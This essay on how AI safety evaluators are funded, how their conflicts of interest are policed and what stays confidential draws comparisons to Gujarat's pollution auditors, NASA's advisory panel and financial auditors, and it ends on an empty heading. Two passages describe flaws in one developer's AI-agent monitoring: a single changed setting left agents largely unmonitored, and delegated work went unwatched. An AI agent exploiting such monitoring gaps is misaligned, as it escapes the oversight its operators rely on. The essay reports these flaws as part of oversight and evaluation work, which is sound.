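The question will become more pressing as AI company staff get richer. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that a $6 billion purchase of employees' shares and a planned stock market listing are turning paper wealth into cash. It raises the question of what happens if this money becomes the main funding for the organizations meant to oversee the company.

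METR's ban on gifts from AI companies' employees deals with the most obvious form of the problem, but METR accepts grants from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. If an Anthropic employee gave to a pooled fund and its managers then chose METR, the employee would arguably not have directed the gift. METR's brief public statement of the rule also leaves open whether it covers former employees who keep their shares. METR could easily clarify both points now, before the sums become large.

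### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment affects what reviewers report comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Heavily polluting plants there had to hire private firms to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

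The system's written rules were strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for filing false reports. But plants that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements.

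The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. Two industrial regions had 473 plants subject to the audits, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to new rules. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
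| Who paid | The plant | A central pool that the researchers raised |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Repeat measurements for a random 20% of readings |
| False reports of compliance | 29% of readings | About 6% |

Engineers from independent colleges did the repeat measurements, or back-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received the highest fee and the least accurate quarter received the lowest. Toward the end of that year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of the plants under the usual system, without warning those auditors, to compare the two groups.

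The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully under the reformed incentives, so the reforms did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

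The reformed plants got random assignment of auditors, the central pool, the fixed fee and the back-checks together, so the effect of each can't be isolated from the experiment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could undermine a higher official fee by paying the auditor on the side. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but it comes from comparisons outside the randomized design.

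This carries over only partly to AI. Pollution has a true level that a second team can measure with the same equipment. A second team could also rerun an evaluator's tests on the same model, but matching results would not show whether those tests could reveal a dangerous tendency. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder still, because a mistaken judgment about a rare catastrophe may never come to light, or only when the catastrophe happens.

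Gujarat also had dozens of broadly interchangeable audit firms, and a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. AI has few evaluators for each kind of risk, and developers have often made no public response to serious findings. Better reports might therefore improve model safety less than they reduced pollution in Gujarat. Much of the auditors' work in Gujarat was also apparently fictitious to begin with, whereas AI evaluators publish their methods and care about their scientific reputations, so better incentives have less to correct.

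The failure of the original safeguards is probably the most relevant part for AI. Gujarat already had certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of decertification, which resemble what people now propose for AI evaluators, but false reporting was still widespread while the plants chose and paid the auditors. A code of conduct for AI evaluators may also need random checks and a change in who pays them. The low audit prices are also a warning about underfunded reviews, because refusing a developer's money does not help much if the evaluator then cannot afford the tests.

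### Pooled funds and levies

A pooled fund would let developers pay for evaluations without paying their evaluators directly. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They expect this to be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, and assessors would have to rotate after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial money.

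This would break the link between a report and a particular client. A developer that disliked a finding would still have to pay into the fund, and the assessor would depend on the fund, not the developer, for its next job. The arrangement would closely resemble the central pool in Gujarat, especially if the fund chose at random among qualified assessors.

The proposed contributions may be too small. Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture. To contribute that much at 0.05%, a company would need annual capital spending of $400 billion. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic's money is meant to build up a new kind of evaluation as well as pay for individual reviews, but the gap is wide. Under a charge based on capital spending, a developer that rents computing power instead of building data centers would also contribute little, even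 if its models are among the most capable. It would be fairer to base the charge on spending on computing, whether rented or owned.

A voluntary fund also depends on its contributors as a group. One company may be unable to punish an assessor, but if every company found the fund too strict, they could all stop paying or press for more lenient managers. Companies that never joined would benefit from public confidence in AI without sharing the cost. The fund would need multi-year commitments from its contributors and a board on which the companies had no majority.

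Under a compulsory levy, developers would have to pay a rate set by law, whether or not they liked the previous year's reports. Many American banks already help pay for their own supervision through such fees. A levy could still fail if developers lobbied the legislature to lower the rate, or if they could choose between several supervisors that relied on their fees. In the second case, the supervisors might compete by being lenient, much as the auditors did in Gujarat. A single national levy with a rate fixed for several years would avoid this, although a developer could still move some of its work abroad.

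The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit evaluators and distribute their funding. It somewhat overstates the need when it describes safety claims as resting entirely on tests by companies or assessors they selected, since government institutes and academics also test models. Combining accreditation and funding is efficient, and evidence from Gujarat suggests that funding works better with checks on quality. But an evaluator would then rely on one organization for both its license and its income. If the clearinghouse came to favor one method of testing, evaluators who used other methods would have no alternative source of either. Letting donors and governments continue to fund some evaluators separately would keep the field more varied.

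### Insurers and governments as payers

One advantage of having insurers pay is that, unlike the other payers, they lose money when a reviewer misses a danger. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection organizations, which now certify cars and medical devices. An AI insurer could similarly offer lower premiums to developers that passed a credible outside review, or hire the evaluators itself.

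Boilers were easier to insure than AI models because they exploded one at a time and often enough for insurers to learn which ones were risky. A failure of a widely used AI model could harm people in many countries at once. Koivula and Tlaie accept that this makes the incentive hard to create, and they call for strong liability laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause.

Even with such laws, an insurer would care only about losses up to its policy limit. A developer with $1 billion of coverage could cause $100 billion of damage, but the insurer would have little financial reason to pay for tests that distinguished a $1 billion loss from a $100 billion one. Insurers may therefore be good funders of reviews of common failures, such as security breaches or faulty medical advice, but poor funders of reviews of the catastrophic risks that METR and SecureBio study.

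Government institutes have no clients to lose, and governments have reason to care about the largest risks. But ministers and legislators can cut the institutes' budgets, and they may be more tempted to do so if a report threatens a company that has promised jobs or supplies the armed forces. Public salaries can also make it hard to recruit the specialists that developers want.

A government can also pay for evaluations without doing all of them itself, as the European AI Office does on a small scale through its contract with METR. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, favored a mix of government and independent evaluations in *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*. It wanted more federal support for independent auditors, including help with access, research funding and computing power. It also wanted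 the government to be able to conduct its own evaluations, as a backstop to make sure the independent auditors were doing their job.

That backstop could work like the back-checks in Gujarat. A government institute could repeat a random sample of the tests that outside evaluators had run, without telling them in advance which ones. This would require far fewer staff than reviewing every model, and it would be useful even while developers continue to pay some evaluators directly. The institute would need access to the same version of each model, with the same settings, and either developers would have to agree to this or the law would have to require it.

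## Checking reviewers for conflicts of interest

A reviewer may own shares in the company under review or hope to work there, and neutral funding and repeat tests do not reveal this. Federal law requires members of the Panel to declare such interests, and makes it a crime to take part in some reviews despite them. AI evaluators mostly follow policies they wrote themselves.

### Federal ethics law and the Panel

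Most members of the Panel are special government employees, so the main federal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, applies to them. It forbids them to take part personally and substantially in a matter they know would affect their own finances. Giving advice counts as taking part, so members can break this law even though the Panel has no power to make decisions.

The law treats the financial interests of a member's spouse, minor children, business partners and employers as the member's own. The same applies to the interests of any organization whose board the member sits on and anyone with whom the member is negotiating a future job. The interests of siblings, parents, adult children and friends do not count.

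The ban covers only "particular matters," the legal term for matters that focus on specific parties or a clearly defined group. Suppose a retired engineer on the Panel owns $200,000 of Boeing shares. He may advise NASA on its general safety culture, but not on whether Boeing's Starliner capsule is ready to carry astronauts, since a delay could cost Boeing money. If he did advise on Starliner, prosecutors would not have to show that the shares influenced his advice. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if he broke the law willfully.

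When members join, they report their investments, outside jobs and similar interests, usually on a confidential form. Ethics officials then look for conflicts with the Panel's work. The public normally cannot see the forms, so it has to trust NASA to check them properly.

If the officials found the engineer's conflict, he could recuse himself from the Starliner review. But the Panel has at most nine members, and he may be the one who understands the capsule best. He could sell the shares instead. If he had paid $50,000 for them, he would have a taxable gain of $150,000. At the common federal rate of 15%, he would owe $22,500, which is more than the maximum of $21,850 he could earn for 25 days on the Panel in 2026. Full-time officials who have to sell can usually postpone this tax by moving the money into approved investments, but special government employees cannot.

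Congress created a waiver for advisory committee members whose financial interests could conflict with their work. The official responsible for the appointment must review the member's financial disclosure and certify in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The ordinary waiver for federal employees is harder to justify, because the official must find that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. Many people who know spacecraft well have worked for the contractors, own their shares or still advise them. Without the waiver for committee members, the Panel would have to lose some of these people or keep them out of the reviews where they are most useful.

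The waiver also gives NASA more influence over the Panel, because the agency under review decides which members' expertise outweighs the risk from their conflicts of interest. An Administrator could grant a waiver to a friendly member who owns shares but refuse one to a critic who does. Anyone may request a copy of a waiver, so outsiders have some chance of noticing favoritism, but they can't learn about refusals this way because a refusal produces no waiver.

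Federal ethics regulations go further than the criminal law. Employees must also consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality, for instance in a matter involving a company they worked for within the past year. If so, they may not take part unless an ethics official authorizes it. Breaking this rule can lead to discipline but is not in itself a crime.

These laws do little about loyalty to NASA. They are meant to protect the government from outside interests, and the impartiality rule does not treat a federal agency as an outside party. A retired NASA manager could therefore review the program he used to run without having a conflict under the rules, even though he might find it painful to report that his old decisions were dangerous. O'Keefe avoided this problem in 2003 by choosing no former NASA employees.

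### The policies of METR and Apollo Research

Federal ethics law does not apply to the staff of a private evaluator working under contract to a developer. The evaluator usually decides which interests its staff must declare and when they must withdraw from a review.

METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in its reports. The test in its policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the facts would trust the assessment materially less. This test can cover conflicts that a fixed list would miss, such as a brother's shares or a close friendship. The result also rightly depends on the person's role, because someone who wrote the verdict had more opportunity to change it than someone who only maintained the testing software.

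The weakness of the test is that insiders have to guess what an outsider would think. In a field where many people have worked together, lived together or dated, insiders may get used to ties that would surprise an outsider. METR could reduce this risk by asking a few people from outside AI to apply the test to a sample of cases.

METR reports social ties and shared offices that connect its staff with people at AI companies. Section 208 would not count either as a financial interest, but an evaluator might still hesitate to call a friend's safety work careless, or might trust the friend's explanation too readily. METR cannot remove all such ties without hiring people who know nobody in the field. It can make its disclosures more useful by saying whether the friends worked on the systems under review, since a friend in sales matters much less than one who designed the safeguards.

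Apollo Research has a stricter rule for financial interests, recusing anyone considered to have one in an organization from evaluating that organization. This is stronger than disclosure because readers don't have to judge whether the interest biased the person's work. But Apollo's published summary doesn't say who decides what counts as a financial interest, or whether a job offer or a relative's shares would count. The rule also covers only interests in the organization under evaluation, so an Apollo employee with shares in OpenAI could apparently evaluate Anthropic, although a damaging report might help OpenAI. Apollo's full internal policy may settle these points.

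The two approaches would work well together. Evaluators could recuse people automatically for the clearest financial conflicts, including job negotiations, and apply METR's broader test to everything else.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is meant to set a common minimum standard for all evaluators. Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and colleagues wrote its first version, which was last updated on December 4, 2025, according to the bibliography of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that METR staff contributed to it, so evaluators helped write the rules that apply to them. Professions often start by writing their own rules, and evaluators know their own working conditions best, but they also have a reason to avoid rules that would disqualify their colleagues.

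The standard concerns a particular evaluation more than the evaluator's whole history. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes most of the standard's conditions, and Bak-Coleman quotes several of those on control and conflicts of interest.

| Subject | Condition in AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| Control | The developer does not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator |
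| Access | The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings |
| Resources | The evaluator has enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests, and enough time for a thorough assessment |
| Autonomy | The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results |
| Transparency | The evaluator is open about its methods |
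| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation |

Several of these conditions bear indirectly on conflicts of interest. For example, a developer that could choose the tests would have little need to influence the people running them. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard presupposes an evaluator with enough access to do an assessment. If a developer turns an organization away, there is no evaluation to apply AEF-1 to, so the standard cannot show whether the developer did so because the organization was too critical.

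AEF-1 adds specific questions about conflicts of interest to the general condition, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Another provision calls for disclosure of a competitor's equity stake in the evaluator. The equity provisions also appear to cover shares held directly by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependent.

The standard ends with a checklist that evaluators fill in themselves and can publish with their reports, as METR did with its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*. Readers can then compare evaluators more easily than if each wrote its own statement. A checklist also makes dishonesty easier to prove, because a false "No" is a clearer breach than a vague omission. But a truthful "No" can give readers too much confidence if the question is too narrow.

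The biosecurity evaluator SecureBio applies its own principles, which expand on the minimum requirements in AEF-1, to every model assessment it conducts.

### The criticisms of December 2026

People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after his November post about how the forum's members were funded. In his second post, on December 3, he called AEF-1 full of loopholes. He objected that the 19-page document ignored a large literature on conflicts of interest outside AI, and noted that the equivalent policy of an international committee of medical journal editors is about a page long.

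His most convincing criticism concerns employment. Because AEF-1 asks whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a competitor, an evaluator can truthfully answer no about someone who left the developer last month or will start there next month. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for instance, considers interests from the 48 months before submission.

Bak-Coleman found three cases in which this wording mattered. The first is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered no to the question about simultaneous employment and disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report.

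METR disclosed more than the question required, but readers still have to guess how much the talks mattered. The timing was also awkward because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a job offer from a company at that stage can include equity worth far more than the salary. There is no sign that the talks changed METR's findings, but it would have been better to keep the evaluator off the assessment, or at least away from its conclusions, until the talks had ended.

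In another case, the researcher Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to the safety document for GPT-4o. He later coauthored a Transluce report evaluating how GPT-4o behaves in conversations about mental health. A reviewer may be reluctant to find fault with a model whose safety work he assisted, even if the company no longer pays him. Persuasion and mental health are different subjects, so the overlap was only partial, and disclosing the earlier work would probably have been enough.

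Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's AEF-1 checklist omitted Cunningham's recent employment. A former employee may be too generous to old colleagues, or too harsh if he left unhappily. He may also know where to look for problems. Readers can weigh these possibilities only if they know about the reviewer's earlier job.

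Bak-Coleman goes slightly too far in suggesting that someone with a pending job offer from the developer could still count as independent under AEF-1. The standard's general condition requires clear disclosure of potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and such an offer is plainly one. An evaluator who concealed it would violate AEF-1 on any natural reading, even if they answered the checklist's specific questions truthfully. Bak-Coleman is right, however, that none of those questions would catch the offer. People filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, so their wording can matter more in practice than the general condition.

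The Forum could fix this by adding one question about whether anyone on the evaluation has worked or consulted for the developer or a direct competitor in the past four years, or discussed a job with either.

Another criticism is that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid control by a rival. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

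A rival's stake would probably make an evaluator too harsh, which is safer for the public than too lenient, at least when the question is whether a model is dangerous. Excessive harshness would still be unfair to OpenAI, which would also have an easy excuse to dismiss a critical finding. AEF-1 should forbid control by competitors as well, since very few evaluators would lose work. For smaller stakes, disclosure seems sufficient.

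According to Bak-Coleman, American heart specialists let a guideline panel member who has a relationship with the maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that relationship affects. An AI evaluator could likewise let a specialist with a conflict of interest explain how a system works but leave the conclusions to others.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to relatives, friends and colleagues. In his invented example, an employee gives his shares to his sister before leaving the developer to found an evaluator, and none of the specific questions would catch this. The general condition probably would, especially if the shares had recently been his. Asking every evaluator about the interests of relatives and close friends would be intrusive, and the question would be hard to answer, since few people know what their siblings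 own. It would be more reasonable to ask evaluators about the interests they know of and anything they have given to a relative in the past few years.

Checking only for shares is too narrow a test, even for spouses. A lead investigator of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident is married to a new board member of OpenAI's foundation, and a board seat can create loyalty without any equity. The federal impartiality rules cover organizations that a spouse serves as a director, and AEF-1 could do the same.

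Adding a question to the questionnaire could address the first of the two remaining criticisms, that donors' stakes go undisclosed. The second, that evaluators want to be invited back, is harder to address this way. Nearly every evaluator would have to disclose that it hopes for future access, so readers would learn little. Adan and colleagues ask the more useful question of whether an evaluator can test a system aggressively without risking its own access to the resources it needs, which depends mainly on the contract.

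### One evaluator under four sets of rules

An invented case, loosely based on Bak-Coleman's, shows how much the rules differ. Maria left a developer ten months ago and has sold all her shares in it. Her brother, who lives in another city and supports himself, owns $80,000 of the developer's shares, a tiny fraction of the company. The developer wants to rehire Maria, and they are discussing her salary. An evaluator is considering her for a team that will assess the developer's newest model.

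Suppose first that she does this work for a federal agency as a special government employee. Because she is in talks with the developer about a job, Section 208 would treat the developer's financial interests as her own, and she would commit a crime by taking part without a waiver. Her former job would also raise a question of impartiality because she left less than a year ago. Her brother's shares would not automatically count, since he is neither her minor child nor a member of her household, but she could still ask an ethics official about them.

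Under AEF-1, the evaluator could truthfully say that she does not simultaneously work for the developer. The general condition would still require the evaluator to disclose her job talks and, almost certainly, her recent job. The conditions quoted above would not require it to take her off the team.

METR would have to consider whether outsiders would trust the assessment materially less if they knew all the facts. Most people would probably trust it less if a reviewer helped write the conclusions while discussing her salary with the developer. METR would then have to mitigate the conflict where possible, perhaps by taking her off the assessment, and disclose whatever remained. Her brother's shares might make little difference alone, but they would strengthen the case for caution.

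The American rules for financial auditors are the strictest about her former job. The Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rules would bar her from helping to audit any period in which she worked for the client, so she could not work on an audit of the past twelve months, which include her last two months there. She would also have to report the job talks to her firm at once and leave the audit, and the firm would review any work she had already done. Her brother's shares would be acceptable unless he held more than 5% of the company or controlled it.

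| Rules | Job she left ten months ago | Brother's $80,000 of shares | Current job talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ethics law | May need an official's authorization | Not automatically a conflict | Must step aside or get a waiver; taking part without one is a crime |
| AEF-1 | Disclose under the general condition | Probably disclose under the general condition | Disclose under the general condition |
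| METR's policy | Mitigate or disclose if it would materially reduce trust | Probably minor alone | Mitigate where possible and disclose what remains |
| Rules for financial auditors | Cannot audit any period when she worked there | Allowed, because the holding is small | Must report the talks and leave the audit |

If Maria waited three months, the federal rule on recent employers would no longer apply to her old job. If she firmly declined the offer, that would remove the strongest federal objection. However long she waited, the auditors' rule would still bar her from any review covering the period when she worked there, because the rule is meant to stop people from checking their own work.

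AI evaluators could adapt that rule by asking whether the person worked on the system under review. If the developer started training the model a year ago, Maria might be assessing decisions that she and her closest colleagues made. If training started six months ago, her inside knowledge might outweigh the remaining risk, provided the job talks had ended.

None of the four sets of rules firmly excludes Maria because of her brother's shares. This seems right for $80,000 of shares held by an independent adult, but it would seem wrong if she had given him the shares last year on the understanding that he would return them, because they would still effectively be hers.

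### Cooling-off periods

An evaluator who declines a job offer during an assessment can still accept a similar one the week after publication. A cooling-off period addresses this by requiring a wait. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that certain senior American bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and that senior audit staff must wait as long before taking a senior financial role at a client. It suggests similar limits for evaluators who want to join a developer they have assessed.

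A one-year wait before joining a developer weakens the temptation but does not remove it. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and expects a developer to pay $800,000. Moving immediately would bring in an extra $3 million over the next five years. Waiting a year would reduce this to $2.4 million, leaving four-fifths of the incentive. The wait may help more by making the developer's promise of a job less reliable, since a fast-growing company may not need the same person in a year.

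Longer waiting periods would remove more of the incentive but would drive away good candidates. Evaluators already struggle to match developers' salaries, and some young researchers may accept lower pay partly because the experience could lead to a job at a developer. If they had to wait three years after each assessment to take such a job, some would go straight to the developer instead.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss a cooling-off period before evaluators may join a developer's competitors. It is mainly meant to protect the developer's secrets, since an evaluator who has seen its internal systems could be very useful to a rival. These restrictions can add up for evaluators who review several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so someone who worked on it could be temporarily barred from most of the best employers in their field.

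A reasonable compromise would be a one-year wait before taking a job at the assessed developer, required only of people who led the assessment or had substantial control over its conclusions. Junior staff who ran tests would only have to report job talks with the developer and step aside while those talks continued. Secrecy can be left to narrower rules on what evaluators may reveal or take with them. If evaluators' pay during the wait were a concern, an independent fund could provide some of it, since payments from the developer would create a new financial tie.

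The opposite rule, requiring people to wait after leaving a developer before evaluating it, would exclude more experts. Bak-Coleman criticizes the number of evaluators who used to work for AI companies or the charities that fund AI safety, citing Page Hedley, the head of the evaluation organization Guidelight, who has worked for both OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman argues that these moves undermine public trust even if the evaluators have sold their shares or changed their views. He may well be right about trust, but the same career paths show how few people have learned the subject anywhere else. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket exclusion of people with past connections to developers impractical and undesirable.

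A one-year wait before evaluating a former employer would restrict reviewers much less than a permanent ban. The person could assess other developers in the meantime, although this might raise concerns about bias against the former employer's competitors. An evaluator could make exceptions for rare specialists and publish the reasons, much as the government does with its waiver for advisers. Someone other than the developer should decide on these exceptions, because the developer might favor reviewers who are friendly to it.

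### Rotation and shareholdings

Long assignments can make evaluators sympathetic to the people they assess, even if nobody offers them a job. They may come to share the staff's assumptions or feel that criticism would be disloyal. Rotation replaces evaluators before they become too sympathetic. For example, the lead partner auditing an American public company must leave the audit after five years and stay off it for another five.

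Rotating evaluators on this pattern would take a lot of people. To keep six evaluators at one developer at all times, an organization would need 12 if each served for five years and then stayed away for five, or 21 if each served for only two years before the five-year break. METR has about 35 employees, including operations and policy staff.

New evaluators would also need time to learn how the developer's systems work. In a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could make the software misidentify an agent's activity and leave it largely unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues report that METR considered this flaw very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Rotating evaluators out just after they acquired such knowledge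 would waste much of what made them useful.

Rotating evaluators between developers would need fewer people, but each developer might fear that the evaluators would carry its secrets to the next. Where evaluators are scarce, Charnock and colleagues suggest a less demanding substitute, in which the embedded team's colleagues from outside the developer periodically review the findings. These reviewers could ask why a criticism disappeared between drafts, or whether the team had accepted an explanation too easily, without needing to learn every detail of the systems. This seems the best option for now, with full rotation every few years once more people have the necessary skills.

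A ban on owning shares in the developer is easier to justify because people can give up shares without losing their expertise. Anthropic already expects its evaluators not to hold equity in the company. Former employees of a private company may have trouble selling their shares, but organized purchases of employees' shares and a stock market listing would remove most of that difficulty. Those who still could not sell should not assess that developer.

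The ban on owning shares should also cover the evaluator's spouse and dependent children, because the evaluator usually benefits from their gains too. It should exempt broad investment funds, which may hold a few shares in nearly every large company, including Anthropic once it is listed. Federal ethics rules make a similar exception for diversified funds. Shares in a direct competitor are harder to decide on, but an evaluator with a large holding in one developer should not write the conclusions about another. Evaluators who sell their shares may miss out on some profit, but the field keeps the people it needs.

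## Agreeing what stays confidential

Developers usually ask evaluators to sign a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information, before giving them access to an unreleased model. This agreement can prevent even reviewers with no conflict of interest from disclosing their findings.

### What the agreements cover

Developers rarely publish these agreements, but they usually cover similar subjects to those in other industries. An agreement normally covers technical details of the model, such as how the developer trained it. It may also cover the engagement itself, so that the evaluator cannot say who it is working for or when the work began. It covers the developer's documents and often the evaluator's own notes.

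Charnock and colleagues list several ways to handle an evaluator's notes, including deletion, review by the developer and escrow. An evaluator that has to delete its notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later, and one that has to show them to the developer may write less candidly. Escrow, in which a neutral party keeps the notes, avoids both problems.

In ordinary commercial agreements, the duty of confidentiality often lasts two to five years, and longer for trade secrets. An evaluator that breaks its agreement may face a court order to stop and a claim for the developer's losses. Even a weak claim would worry a small nonprofit, because defending a lawsuit is expensive even if the nonprofit wins. The developer could also withdraw the evaluator's access.

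METR did its early testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude entirely under nondisclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. OpenAI described the GPT-4 testing in its published safety document and acknowledged some limits, such as the testers' lack of access to the final version. METR later asked people not to say that it had audited either model. When only the developer may report on a confidential test, the public can easily find the test more reassuring than the evaluator intended.

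### Which secrets are legitimate

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both are good reasons. An evaluator that published a way around a model's safeguards before the developer had fixed the weakness could cause the kind of harm it was testing for.

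According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favors maximum transparency but would withhold test data on weapons and cyberattacks, along with insights into how to bypass safeguards. This is partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep the tests out of training data, where a model could learn the answers.

These reasons do not justify hiding who paid for a review or that it went badly. A rough test is whether the developer would want the same information kept secret if the review had been favorable. For example, a developer that would announce METR's approval cannot reasonably call METR's involvement a trade secret when METR disapproves. Some unfavorable findings contain dangerous details, but the evaluator can usually say how serious a flaw is without explaining how to exploit it.

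| Information | Harm from revealing it | When secrecy could end |
|---|---|---|
| An unfixed security flaw | Attackers could use it | Soon after the developer fixes it |
| Instructions for making weapons | Someone could follow them | Possibly never |
| Training methods and computing capacity | Rivals could copy them or plan around them | After a few years, when they are out of date |
| Data about customers and other third parties | Loss of privacy or breach of other contracts | When the law and those contracts allow |
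| The existence of a review | It may reveal an unreleased model | At the model's release, or after a few months |
| An unfavorable conclusion | Embarrassment and lost sales | There is no good reason for secrecy |

A single expiry date would therefore be too short for some secrets and far too long for others. When METR found that Anthropic was not monitoring some of the work its AI agents delegated to other agents, Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. A five-year ban on mentioning that bug would have lasted almost five years longer than necessary.

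### The Panel's open meetings and closed briefings

Members of the Panel also learn secrets. In an ethics briefing for its advisory committees, NASA (2024) compares members to insiders and warns them not to misuse nonpublic information. For example, a member who hears about a serious defect in a spacecraft may not sell the manufacturer's shares or tip off a friend before the news is public. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees, including special government employees, to reveal a company's trade secrets without authorization. Export controls restrict sharing much technical data about spacecraft with foreigners, even inside the United States.

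Otherwise, openness is the default. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to announce their meetings, admit the public and make their records available. The Panel's charter from NASA opens its records to inspection and copying, subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold certain kinds of information, including classified material and trade secrets. Someone who thinks NASA has withheld too much can sue to have a judge decide.

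The Panel nevertheless does much of its work in private. Its charter allows fact-finding, preparatory and administrative meetings as well as full ones. Federal regulations exempt these meetings from the open-meeting rule if members only collect information, prepare papers or deal with administration. NASA's engineers and contractors can therefore brief members privately before the Panel deliberates in public. NASA could also close all or part of a formal meeting, but the Administrator would have to explain in writing which legal exception applied, such as the protection of classified information or trade secrets.

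Panel members could form a view during a private briefing meant only for collecting information, then announce it at the public meeting, and outsiders would have trouble telling. But NASA cannot hide the Panel's existence, membership or charter, and it has to justify closing a formal meeting. An AI developer and an evaluator, by contrast, can simply agree to make secrecy the default.

### METR's six levels

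METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and labels documents and chat channels accordingly. The system, as METR described it in February 2026, has its strictest rules for unreleased models. METR gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which developer made the model. Only researchers evaluating the model may see its answers, and they use a separate, secret copy of METR's software.

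New METR employees practice answering awkward questions, because small slips can reveal a lot. METR warns them about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens and about betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Even denying that METR has access to one company's model can leak information, because it makes it easier to guess whose model METR does have.

Apollo Research also shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. It gives every new project the highest level of secrecy by default, and anyone who wants to lower it has to justify the change. Developers probably share more because of these precautions.

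But silos make it harder for an evaluator to catch its own mistakes. Colleagues who can't see a model's answers can't notice that the team has misread them, or that another model behaved in the same odd way a month earlier. Silos also conflict with Charnock and colleagues' proposal that staff who do not work inside the developer periodically review the embedded team's findings. METR could keep the silos and still get this review by naming one or two reviewers at the start of each project, who would be bound by the same secrecy but take no part in the work. This would increase the risk of a leak only slightly.

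The public also loses some expert comment. METR tells its staff to base remarks about developers only on public information and, outside official communications, to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to a certain capability. This is sensible because a casual remark could expose a secret project, but it also means that the people who know most about unreleased models are often the least free to correct mistakes about them.

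Secrecy about engagements also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a developer drops its harshest evaluators.

### The FrontierMath benchmark

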